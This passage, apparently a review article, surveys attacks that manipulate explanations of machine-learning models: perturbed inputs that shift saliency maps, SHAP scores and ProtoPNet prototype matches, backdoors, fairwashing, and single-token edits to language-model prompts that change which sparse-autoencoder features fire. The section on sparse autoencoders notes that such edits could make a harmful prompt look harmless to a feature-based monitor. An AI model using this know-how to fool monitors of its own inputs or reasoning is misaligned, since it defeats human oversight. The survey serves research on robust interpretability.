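# How explanations of AI models can be manipulated: saliency maps, prototype networks and other methods

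## How explanation methods work and what an attack on them changes

An explanation method shows which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to its output. For a photograph, the usual result is a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance to the prediction. For a loan application, it is a list of the applicant's details with a score for each. Most such methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model has been trained. Other models have a built-in explanation, which the user reads from the steps the model takes to reach its prediction. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and doctors or regulators may use them to decide whether to trust one. All of these users assume that neither the explanation nor the prediction could change much without the other.

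*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that this assumption can fail. The researchers altered a photograph that a neural network correctly labels "trailer truck", changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network still labelled it a trailer truck, but the saliency maps from three different methods shifted to a spot the researchers had picked in advance, a cloud above the truck. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), who surveyed the field in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, know of no earlier attack on an explanation method. Later attackers could make a map display a written message.

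Whether the map with the cloud is *wrong* is less obvious than it looks. That depends on what a saliency map measures.

### Explanations computed after training

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map. Let S be the score that the network gives to the predicted class. For each pixel, one computes the derivative of S, which is how fast S changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount. One then takes absolute values and divides by their total, so that the map sums to 1. The map can be misleading because a derivative only describes how S behaves very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives x no importance, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

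Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ (for images, usually a black picture) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy example, with a baseline of 0, the integral includes the stretch where the output rises, so x receives a score of 1. In general, the pixel scores add up to the model's output at x minus its output at x′. Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

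*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which redistributes the class score backward from the output, one layer at a time. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes the amount (zᵢⱼ/zⱼ)Rⱼ to each neuron i in the layer below, where zᵢⱼ is i's contribution to j and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT, which Ghorbani and colleagues used on the truck alongside the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, is a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can produce different maps for two networks whose outputs agree on every possible input.

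Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero: ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). For a common VGG network, this gives a heat map of only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the photograph.

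All of these methods need the model's internals, and Noppel and Wressnegger call them white-box explanations in *SoK*, a systematization of the attacks. Black-box explanations need only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, and the two that matter most here are LIME and SHAP. LIME, the subject of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen features removed, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation is somewhat uncertain because the copies are generated at random.

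SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. It treats the features as entering the model one at a time, with reference values in place of those that have not yet entered. A feature's score is the change in output when it enters, averaged over all possible orders of entry. An input with a few thousand features has too many orders to try, so programs estimate the average.

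LIME and SHAP query a model mostly on artificial inputs, which combine features in ways that no applicant or patient ever had. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs it doesn't receive in actual use, and a dishonest developer can exploit this.

Explanation methods disagree even without an attacker. For the function min(x₁, x₂), moving from a baseline of x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 to the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the path, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this case, acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Explanations of real models also differ widely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods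 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. Saying that an explanation "changed" therefore means little unless the same method, with the same settings, produced both versions.

### Rudin's case for built-in explanations

Cynthia Rudin thinks that post-hoc explanation is a mistake when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

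An explanation can also match a model's outputs without matching how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model that never receives a person's race can still look, from outside, like one that uses it. The linear model might therefore be unfaithful to COMPAS's computation even if it reproduces the scores well.

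Rudin makes a different objection to saliency maps, that they leave out too much. A map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network did with them. One pair of maps in the paper shows the evidence that a dog is a Siberian husky and the evidence that the same dog is a transverse flute, and the two look almost identical. This objection is probably stronger against gradient methods than the argument from imperfect agreement, which applies best to LIME. LIME builds an imitation of the model, which can be inaccurate, whereas a gradient map shows a derivative, usually correctly.

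Rudin proposes instead constraining the model from the start so that people can follow it. Rudin calls the common objection that this reduces accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a black box, and suggests that the law might forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

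Photographs are harder, since a short list of rules about pixels would not help anyone. For photographs, Rudin points to prototype networks, which classify an image by its similarity to stored pieces of training images. She writes that their explanations are "the actual computations of the model", which is a claim about faithfulness. Many people have also concluded that built-in explanations are harder to manipulate. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes this as a common belief that nobody had comprehensively checked.

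### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*. Its encoder, an ordinary convolutional network, first turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that describes a patch of the image. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The model also stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. It has ten for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species in the main experiment.

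For each prototype the model computes the squared distance d to the vector at every one of the 49 positions and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

The ε in this formula is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. It is unrelated to the attacker's budget, which researchers also call ε. If ε were 0.0001, an exact match would score 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 would score 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 would score only 0.7, so a high score requires the two vectors to be nearly identical. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the image. It then computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. In one example, a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype from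 the head of that species and 4.392 against one from the wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Its objective rewards correct labels, pulls some patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that cannot be viewed as an image. The second stage, prototype projection, replaces each prototype with the closest latent patch from a training image of the same class, so that each prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts only the class weights. A prototype starts with weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, and the optimisation drives the negative weights towards zero, because the designers wanted the model to rely on evidence for a class ("this looks like a woodpecker's head")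 and avoid reasoning by elimination ("this does not look like a sparrow, so it is a woodpecker").

The last step is to create the display for the user. The software stretches the 7 by 7 grid of scores over the photograph as a heat map and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of the heat map's values. It makes the picture of the prototype from its source image in the same way. The display normally has room for only the few prototypes with the highest scores.

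Accuracy hardly suffers, and Rudin's argument depends on that. Across six encoders, on cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet ranged from 2.9 percentage points better than the same encoder without prototypes to 3.5 points worse. The weak spot is the display, because the scores enter the decision but the heat map and the rectangle do not. They are made afterwards by translating the scores into pixels. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, lists misplaced rectangles among the open problems. It also notes that a similarity score does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

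Later designs keep the general plan. PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence value between 0 and 1, allows only positive class weights and omits projection. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its encoder and builds each prototype from several small patches, which it compares with the input by the angle between vectors. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named and labelled, such as a wing colour, instead of prototypes. It first predicts these concepts and then predicts the class from them.

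### What an attacker alters and what an attacker wants

Attacks on explanations differ in what the attacker can touch and in what must look normal afterwards. Write f for the model, x for the input and g(f, x) for the explanation. In the truck experiment the attacker replaces x by a similar x′ such that the prediction stays the same and g(f, x′) differs from g(f, x). Someone who controls the model can leave the inputs alone and replace f. The most worrying aim reverses the roles, so that the prediction changes and the explanation stays as it was. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish ten common attacks in this notation, and Noppel and Wressnegger sort them by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. The main types are these:

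| Attack | What the attacker alters | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attack | one input, slightly | kept | changed |
| Model manipulation | the model's parameters | kept on nearly all inputs | changed |
| Disguised backdoor | the training, then a trigger in the input | changed | kept |
| Red-herring backdoor | the training, then a trigger in the input | changed | changed to a false lead |
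| Fairwashing | the system that produces the explanation | kept | changed to look fair |

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a corner of the image. Attackers usually plant it by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. Fairwashing is unusual because the attacker may be the company that owns the model, and the victim may be whoever asked for the explanation.

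"Kept" can also mean two things when the attacker changes the model. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish a manipulated model that is about as accurate as the original from one that gives the same answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they err on different ones. Both would pass an accuracy test before deployment, and only a comparison of individual predictions would show that the decisions had changed along with the explanations.

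### How the search for a perturbation works

To keep changes to an input from being noticed, the attacker limits their size to a perturbation budget, also written ε. The most common measure is the maximum norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) attacked ProtoPNet with a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range, the same as in the truck experiment. Other norms limit the total change or the number of pixels that change.

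Attackers usually search within the budget by projected gradient descent (PGD). They choose a quantity to increase. In an ordinary attack this is the model's error, and in an attack on an explanation it is some measure of how far the explanation has moved. For the truck it was the sum of the saliency scores inside the cloud. The program computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel one small step up or down according to the sign of its gradient, returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value, and repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues took 40 steps of 2/255. A pixel that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit after four steps, so the remaining steps are for finding a better combination of changes within that limit. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps, then kept the version whose map had changed most among those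 that still had the original label.

An attack on a gradient map needs a second derivative, because the map is itself a derivative. This is an obstacle in networks made of ReLU units, whose response consists of straight pieces, because the second derivative is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape during the search. The images they found also worked against the original network.

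PGD in this form requires full access to the model. A patient who wanted to mislead a hospital's classifier would rarely have that access, but the company that supplied the classifier would.

### Robust and faithful explanations

An explanation is robust if small changes to the input cannot change it much, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. The two are easy to confuse, but the truck example shows how they differ. Ghorbani and colleagues say that their attack does not break the saliency methods. The gradient map measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one particular input. The perturbation changes the input and therefore the network's sensitivities, which the new map shows correctly. On this view, the fragility is in the network, and the map that highlights the cloud is as faithful as the original map.

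That doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, but it does affect what a good defence would be, because any explanation can be made robust by making it less faithful to the model. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be useless, yet perfectly robust, because no perturbation could move the highlight. An explanation is automatically both robust and faithful only in simple cases. For example, the gradient map of a linear model is both, because the gradient is the same at every input.

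Robustness can help an attacker. Someone who plants a disguised backdoor wants the explanation to stay the same while the prediction changes, which is easier when the explanation barely reacts to anything. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that different notions of robustness may conflict when attackers have opposite aims, and that researchers often use the same phrase for different notions.

The distinction is harder to apply to ProtoPNet. The model adds up the same similarity scores that it shows the user, so the explanation is faithful by design as a description of the arithmetic. But most users see two small pictures side by side and conclude that the model matched one bird's head with another's. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also require that two patches be similar for the network exactly when they look similar to a person. The similarity formula doesn't guarantee this, because d is a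 distance between two vectors, and the encoder that produces them is as opaque as any other deep network.

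## Experiments that alter the input to change a post-hoc explanation

The truck and the cloud came from a larger experiment. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that a compact network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They attacked the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with three goals. The top-k attack lowers the combined importance of the k pixels that scored highest at the start. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance) as far as it can. The targeted attack, which produced the cloud, concentrates importance in a region that the attacker picks.

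The researchers measured how much the maps changed by counting how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack, and by the rank correlation, which compares the whole ordering of the pixels. The top-k and mass-centre attacks did about equally well on both measures, although the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly. The network's labels stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. The researchers give only example pictures for the targeted attack, because each photograph needs its own target region and an average would mean little.

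Ghorbani and colleagues also ran a control that randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels. Under each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An unrelated map would share about 2% by chance, so the noisy maps may still have resembled the originals, but much of the overlap was clearly lost without an attacker. The noise had little effect on the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the centre of mass, which follows that shape, also agreed best with the researchers' own impression of how much a map had changed, so it is probably their most useful measure.

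Their test of influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most, had a cleaner control. The researchers trained the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 photographs. After an attack with a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five, and the rankings before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Slightly larger random noise left a rank correlation of 0.8. In one case the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower rose after the attack, but the training images given as the explanation were now pink and red roses. Researchers have also attacked the inputs of prototype networks, which likewise explain predictions by pointing to training images.

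### Copying the explanation of another picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder goal. They wanted the whole map to match a target map t of their choice, while all the class probabilities stayed where they were. Their program alters the picture x into x′ so as to minimise

‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

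where f(x) is the network's output and g(f, x) is the explanation. The part before the plus sign is small when the explanation resembles the target, and the part after it is small when the output has not changed. The constant γ sets how much the output counts compared with the explanation.

Gradient descent on this formula runs into the obstacle that Ghorbani and colleagues met, the zero second derivative of ReLU networks. During the search, the program therefore replaces each ReLU with a softplus unit:

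softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

This is a smooth curve that comes closer to the ReLU as β grows. Raising β from 10 to 100 during the search gave slightly better results. The researchers then tested each finished picture on the original ReLU network, because fooling a slightly different network would not show that the original can be fooled.

They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a common image network trained on ImageNet. Each run took two random photographs, computed the explanation of one, and altered the other until its explanation looked like the first one's. The six methods were the gradient map, Integrated Gradients, LRP, the gradient multiplied by the input, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) and pattern attribution (which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns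 before propagating back). In their illustrated example, a picture of a dog gets the explanation of a cat picture under every method. The same attack made a map display the message "this explanation was manipulated".

The predicted class stayed the same in every case, and the median change in the output probabilities was on the order of 0.001. Three other image networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, gave comparable results for the gradient map, so the weakness isn't specific to VGG-16. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute it to the curvature of the network's output and propose smoothing the explanations as a remedy.

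It is less certain how visible the changes are. The formula has no term for their size, and the researchers set no limit like the 8 levels per pixel. They measured afterwards how similar the pictures were, partly by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. They also inspected the pictures by eye and posted all of them online, but they did not test whether other people would notice the changes.

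### Attacks that use only the outputs

Repeating these experiments requires the network's gradients, which outsiders rarely have. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed that an attacker needs only the model's outputs, provided they include the explanation. The paper's program, AttaXAI, makes many randomly perturbed copies of a picture, submits each to the model, and scores the results with essentially the same formula as Dombrowski and colleagues. It then moves the picture towards the perturbations that scored well, which in effect estimates the gradient, and repeats the process.

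The researchers allowed 50,000 queries per picture, though in many runs progress stopped after about 25,000. They tested 100 pairs of pictures in each setting, with five explanation methods and four combinations of network and dataset, and no label changed. Guided backpropagation was the hardest method to manipulate on VGG-16 and MobileNet but among the easiest on an Inception network, so a test on one network is not a sound basis for choosing a robust explanation method for another.

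AttaXAI works only if every query returns an explanation. A service that explains its decisions to users meets this requirement, although a limit on the number of queries would presumably slow an attacker.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that replaces the long search with a single blending step. Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a dog and its second guess is a cat. The attacker looks for a picture that the model classifies as a cat with very high confidence, requests the explanation for that picture, and keeps only the most important pixels. The attacker then blends those pixels faintly into the same positions in the dog photograph. The attacker needs no access to the model beyond its predictions and explanations, but does need a supply of cat pictures and enough queries to find a good one.

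Pesce and colleagues copied between 1% and 80% of the important pixels and varied the strength of the blend from 3% to 15%. They measured the change in an explanation as the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, divided by the total of the original map, so values can exceed 100%. As a control, they added random noise. The table gives their ImageNet results for ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, with a 6% blend and 20% of the important pixels copied. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference inputs to approximate Shapley values.

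| Explanation method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 68.9% | 58.3% | 84.7% | 49.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |

In these settings, the model's confidence in its original class changed by 2 to 3.5 percentage points under attack and by 0.7 to 1.3 points under noise.

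The attack by Pesce and colleagues clearly works on the transformer. On ResNet-18, noise alone produces most of the effect, and when the attacker copies only 1% of the important pixels, noise changes Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP more than the attack does. The attack can disrupt an explanation, but unlike Dombrowski and colleagues, the attacker can't choose where the highlight goes.

A 3% blend moves no pixel by more than about 8 of 255 brightness levels, about the same limit as in the truck experiment. A 15% blend can move a pixel by 38 levels. Pesce and colleagues chose this range to run from unnoticeable to quite visible. Measured by SSIM, the altered pictures stay close to the originals, though not quite as close as the noisy ones, and again nobody showed them to viewers. A drawback of the strongest settings is that they also change the model's confidence. With DeepLIFT SHAP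 on ResNet-18, the average confidence moved by almost 17 points.

### Tree models in computer security

Security companies often use tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, to flag phishing sites and hostile network traffic. Analysts then read SHAP scores to see what set off an alert. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) used four security datasets to test random forests, which average their trees' predictions, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the combined error of the earlier ones.

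Their attacks aimed at the prediction, and they recorded what happened to the SHAP scores along the way. One attack, called ZOO, estimates the gradient by nudging one feature at a time. A tree's output doesn't change until a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so on XGBoost most nudges gave no signal and the attack amounted to little more than random noise. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 across the perturbation sizes, against 0.981 without an attack. The SHAP scores moved all the same, so an analyst could get a different reason for the same alert. (The model was not actually robust. Another attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient, cut the average accuracy to 0.362.)

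It is hard to tell from the study how far the scores moved, because Rajhans and Khawarey summarise the drift in an Explainability Stability Index that is relative to each model's own drift. For each perturbation size, they divide the average drift by the drift at the largest size, and the index is 1 minus the mean of these ratios. A model with tiny drift can therefore get the same index as a model with huge drift. The index would be 0.5 if drift grew in proportion to the perturbation, and close to 0 if drift reached its full size at once. Under ZOO, XGBoost had an index between 0.06 and 0.16 and the random forests between 0.14 and 0.29, so most of the drift was already present at very small perturbations.

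Because of this, in one of the researchers' own comparisons, on a dataset of encrypted traffic under the random-search attack, XGBoost came out as more stable than the random forest, although XGBoost's average drift was about ten times as large. Even the tenfold difference is doubtful, because the software expresses SHAP scores in different units for the two kinds of model. When the researchers repeated the ZOO experiments with five random seeds, XGBoost had the lower index in all five on one dataset but in only three of five on another. The claim that boosted trees have less stable explanations than random forests is therefore tentative.

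The attacks change each feature independently, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Some of the altered records could not come from any real connection, because the number of bytes in network traffic depends on the number of packets.

### Sparse autoencoders in language models

A language model turns a prompt into vectors of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates them. It converts an activation vector h into a list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

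z = φ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here φ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each position in z is called a feature (different from an input feature, such as an applicant's age), and it fires when its value is above zero. Researchers read the texts on which a feature fires and label it in ordinary words. The labels of the features that fire on a prompt then serve as an explanation of what the model has represented.

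Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily someone could change which features fire. In each attack, they either replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) or added one at the end of the prompt. Their program uses gradients to find promising tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The models were Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, all small and openly available, and the prompts were short, mostly between 5 and 30 tokens.

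Changing one token was often enough to change which features fired. In the main experiment, on Gemma2-9B, the overlap between the original set of firing features and the new set fell to between 20% and 30%. When Li and colleagues tried to match the features of an unrelated prompt, a single token nearly doubled the overlap with them. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they selected. These figures are averages over every position in the prompt, so an attacker who could choose the best position would probably do better. The researchers consistently failed only at switching on the features that had the lowest initial values, and they suspect that many of these never fire on any input.

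The researchers also tested whether the attack changed the broad meaning encoded in the model's activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations directly, to detect one broad property of each prompt, such as whether it was harmful. After the attack, the probes missed the property slightly more often, by at most 4.5 percentage points. The activations still encoded the prompt's broad meaning, although the autoencoder's explanation of it had changed.

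An attacker could therefore make a harmful prompt look harmless to a monitor that uses these features. Probes may not be safer monitors, because this attack targeted the autoencoder and one that targeted the probe might also succeed. The probes also can't rule out a subtler change in meaning, which is fairly likely when one token makes up a tenth of the prompt.

As a control, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the firing features stayed the same. That is far more than under attack, but changing about a third of the explanation is still a large effect for one synonym. None of the synonyms switched any of the selected individual features on or off, so a user can rely more on one particular feature than on the whole list.

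### Comparing the attacks

The attacks differ in what they require and in what counts as a small change:

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Limit on the change to the input | Measure of the change in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | the model's parameters | 8 brightness levels per pixel | overlap of top pixels, rank correlation, shift in centre of mass |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | the model's parameters | no fixed limit | similarity to the target map |
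| Tamam and colleagues | class probabilities and explanations, 50,000 queries | no fixed limit | squared distance to the target map |
| Pesce and colleagues | predictions, explanations, a supply of pictures | a blend of 3% to 15% in selected pixels | total difference relative to the original map |
| Rajhans and Khawarey | predictions only, for the tree models | 0.3 standard deviations per feature | average drift of SHAP scores |
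| Li and colleagues | the parameters of the model and the autoencoder | one token | overlap of firing features |

Results in different rows can't be compared directly, and even comparing results on the same measure can mislead. Tamam and colleagues report an average error of 0.00000082 for VGG-16 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and an error a thousand times smaller on ImageNet. The smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better match, because a map that sums to 1 has far smaller scores when it spreads them over 50,000 pixels than over 1,000. If their maps sum to 1, as those of Dombrowski and colleagues do, the typical error per pixel on ImageNet is larger than the average pixel's score. The match could still look good, because saliency maps put most of their weight on a few pixels. Tamam and colleagues also say that a smaller distance did not always make a more convincing attack. *Smoothed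 Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two maps, partly because it allows comparisons between datasets.

A fair measure of robustness would also account for how much the input changed. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) points out that two altered texts can shift an explanation equally far even though one keeps the original meaning much better. It proposes scoring an explanation method by both the change in the explanation and the change in the text, so that a method counts as more robust if only large edits can shift its explanations.

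*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes the more basic objection that scores from attacks depend on how robust the model itself is. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' point about the truck, where the map correctly showed the sensitivities of a fragile network. *Rethinking Robustness* proposes comparing explanations for inputs that the model treats as similar. A large difference between those explanations would be evidence against the explanation method, because the model's fragility would be a less likely cause.

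### Explanations that nobody attacks

None of these experiments measures how often explanations fail in ordinary use. An attack searches among inputs similar to the original for the one that disrupts the explanation most. If it succeeds on 100 photographs out of 100, then each photograph has a similar image on which the explanation fails, but such images might be so rare that no camera would ever produce one.

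The controls suggest that explanations can also change substantially when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In one experiment, random noise that shifted every pixel by 8 levels removed over 70% of the top pixels from the explanation. In another, swapping one word for a synonym replaced a third of the features. However, these changes differ from ordinary variation, because real cameras don't shift every pixel by exactly 8 levels and people who rephrase a prompt usually change more than one word.

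The experiments also measure only how much an explanation changes from the original, so a method that always highlighted the same wrong part of the picture would pass every test. To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would need ordinary repeated inputs, such as two scans of the same patient, and an independent way to know what the model used.

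## Experiments that alter the input to change a prototype explanation

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tried the same kind of attack on PrototypeDL, a small model with built-in explanations. PrototypeDL is related to ProtoPNet but compares whole images, rather than patches, with its prototypes. The experiment used pictures of single digits. One unaltered picture of a 2 was 0.23 away from its nearest prototype, which was also a 2. After the attack, the model still labelled the picture a 2, but the nearest of its 15 prototypes, which serves as the explanation for the label, was now a 0.

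The search increased the distances to the prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the distances to the others, with a penalty for changing the label. Each pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range. That is about ten times the limit in the truck experiment, but a simple digit stays readable under much larger changes than a photograph.

The altered 2 ended up at a middling distance from all 15 prototypes, and a 0 happened to be slightly closer than the rest. It did not really resemble a 0, even in the latent space. Its distance to that prototype fell only from 1.1 to 0.94, while its distances to the two prototypes of a 2 rose from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The label could stay the same because the last layer combines all the distances. In four of the five such examples that Zheng and colleagues print, the nearest prototype became a different digit, while the altered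 7 stayed closest to a 7. Over the whole test set, the altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the closest other digit. The attack mostly erased the information in the explanation, and a user who could see the distances might have noticed that no prototype matched well.

Zheng and colleagues trace the weakness to the encoder. PrototypeDL belongs to a family called self-explaining models, whose output has the form

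f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The encoder stage produces the values h, which describe the input in terms of concepts or prototypes, and θ holds the weight of each. The designers of this family wanted explanations that small changes to the input could not disturb, so they measured how far the weights move relative to the concepts:

‖θ(x*) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖

The largest value of this ratio over all permitted perturbations x* is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. PrototypeDL uses the same weights for every input, so its ratio is always zero, the best possible value. The attack changed h, which the criterion does not restrict, without changing the weights. A large change in h even lowers a nonzero ratio, because it increases the denominator.

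The other model they attacked, a self-explaining neural network with 12 concepts, computes new weights for each input. They tried to alter a 9 so that it had the concept values of a 2. The altered digit's concept values were often closer to those of a digit from another class than an ordinary digit's values are to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class. The weights hardly changed, though the researchers had expected them to become those of a 2. They suggest training the encoder on attacked images or limiting its Lipschitz constant. Later work on prototype networks takes up both ideas.

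### Matching a bird's head to its stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues studied this question in ProtoPNet. They require the network to give two patches a high similarity score if and only if a person finds them alike. They argue that pointing at two patches helps a listener only if the listener finds them alike for the same reasons.

Their head-on-stomach experiment tests whether a high score guarantees a visible likeness. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as encoders. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as the head of a bird of the same species, which the network had found on the head in the photograph. Then they chose a place where the prototype made no sense, such as the stomach. PGD searched for the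 change to the image that maximised

(average similarity at the new place) − (average similarity at the old place)

They used the budget of 8/255 and the 40 steps described earlier, and added noise only to the patches that mattered for these two scores. In their examples, the prototype of a head now matches the stomach, in one case with a higher score than the real head had received. The scores were often above 4, which is very high for these models. Every altered photograph kept its correct label.

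To measure how often this works, they attacked 200 correctly classified test photographs. They tried the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph and counted a success if at least one came to match a different patch better than its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This definition of success is generous because only one of the five prototypes has to change its match and the new patch can be anywhere, so some successes may have moved the match to a neighbouring patch that a user would accept. An attacker can therefore nearly always move a match, but the rates don't measure how often the new match is as absurd as one between a head and a stomach.

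Adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images with their correct labels, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Hoffmann and colleagues had been unsure whether adversarial training would help, because it is meant to stop perturbations from changing the predicted label, which their attack did not try to do.

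The underlying classifiers were also fragile in this test. When an attacker with the same budget tried to change the predicted label, the accuracy of both normally trained models was 0.0%. As in the truck experiment, the network is fragile, and the similarity scores still describe its computation correctly.

### JPEG compression as a hidden cue

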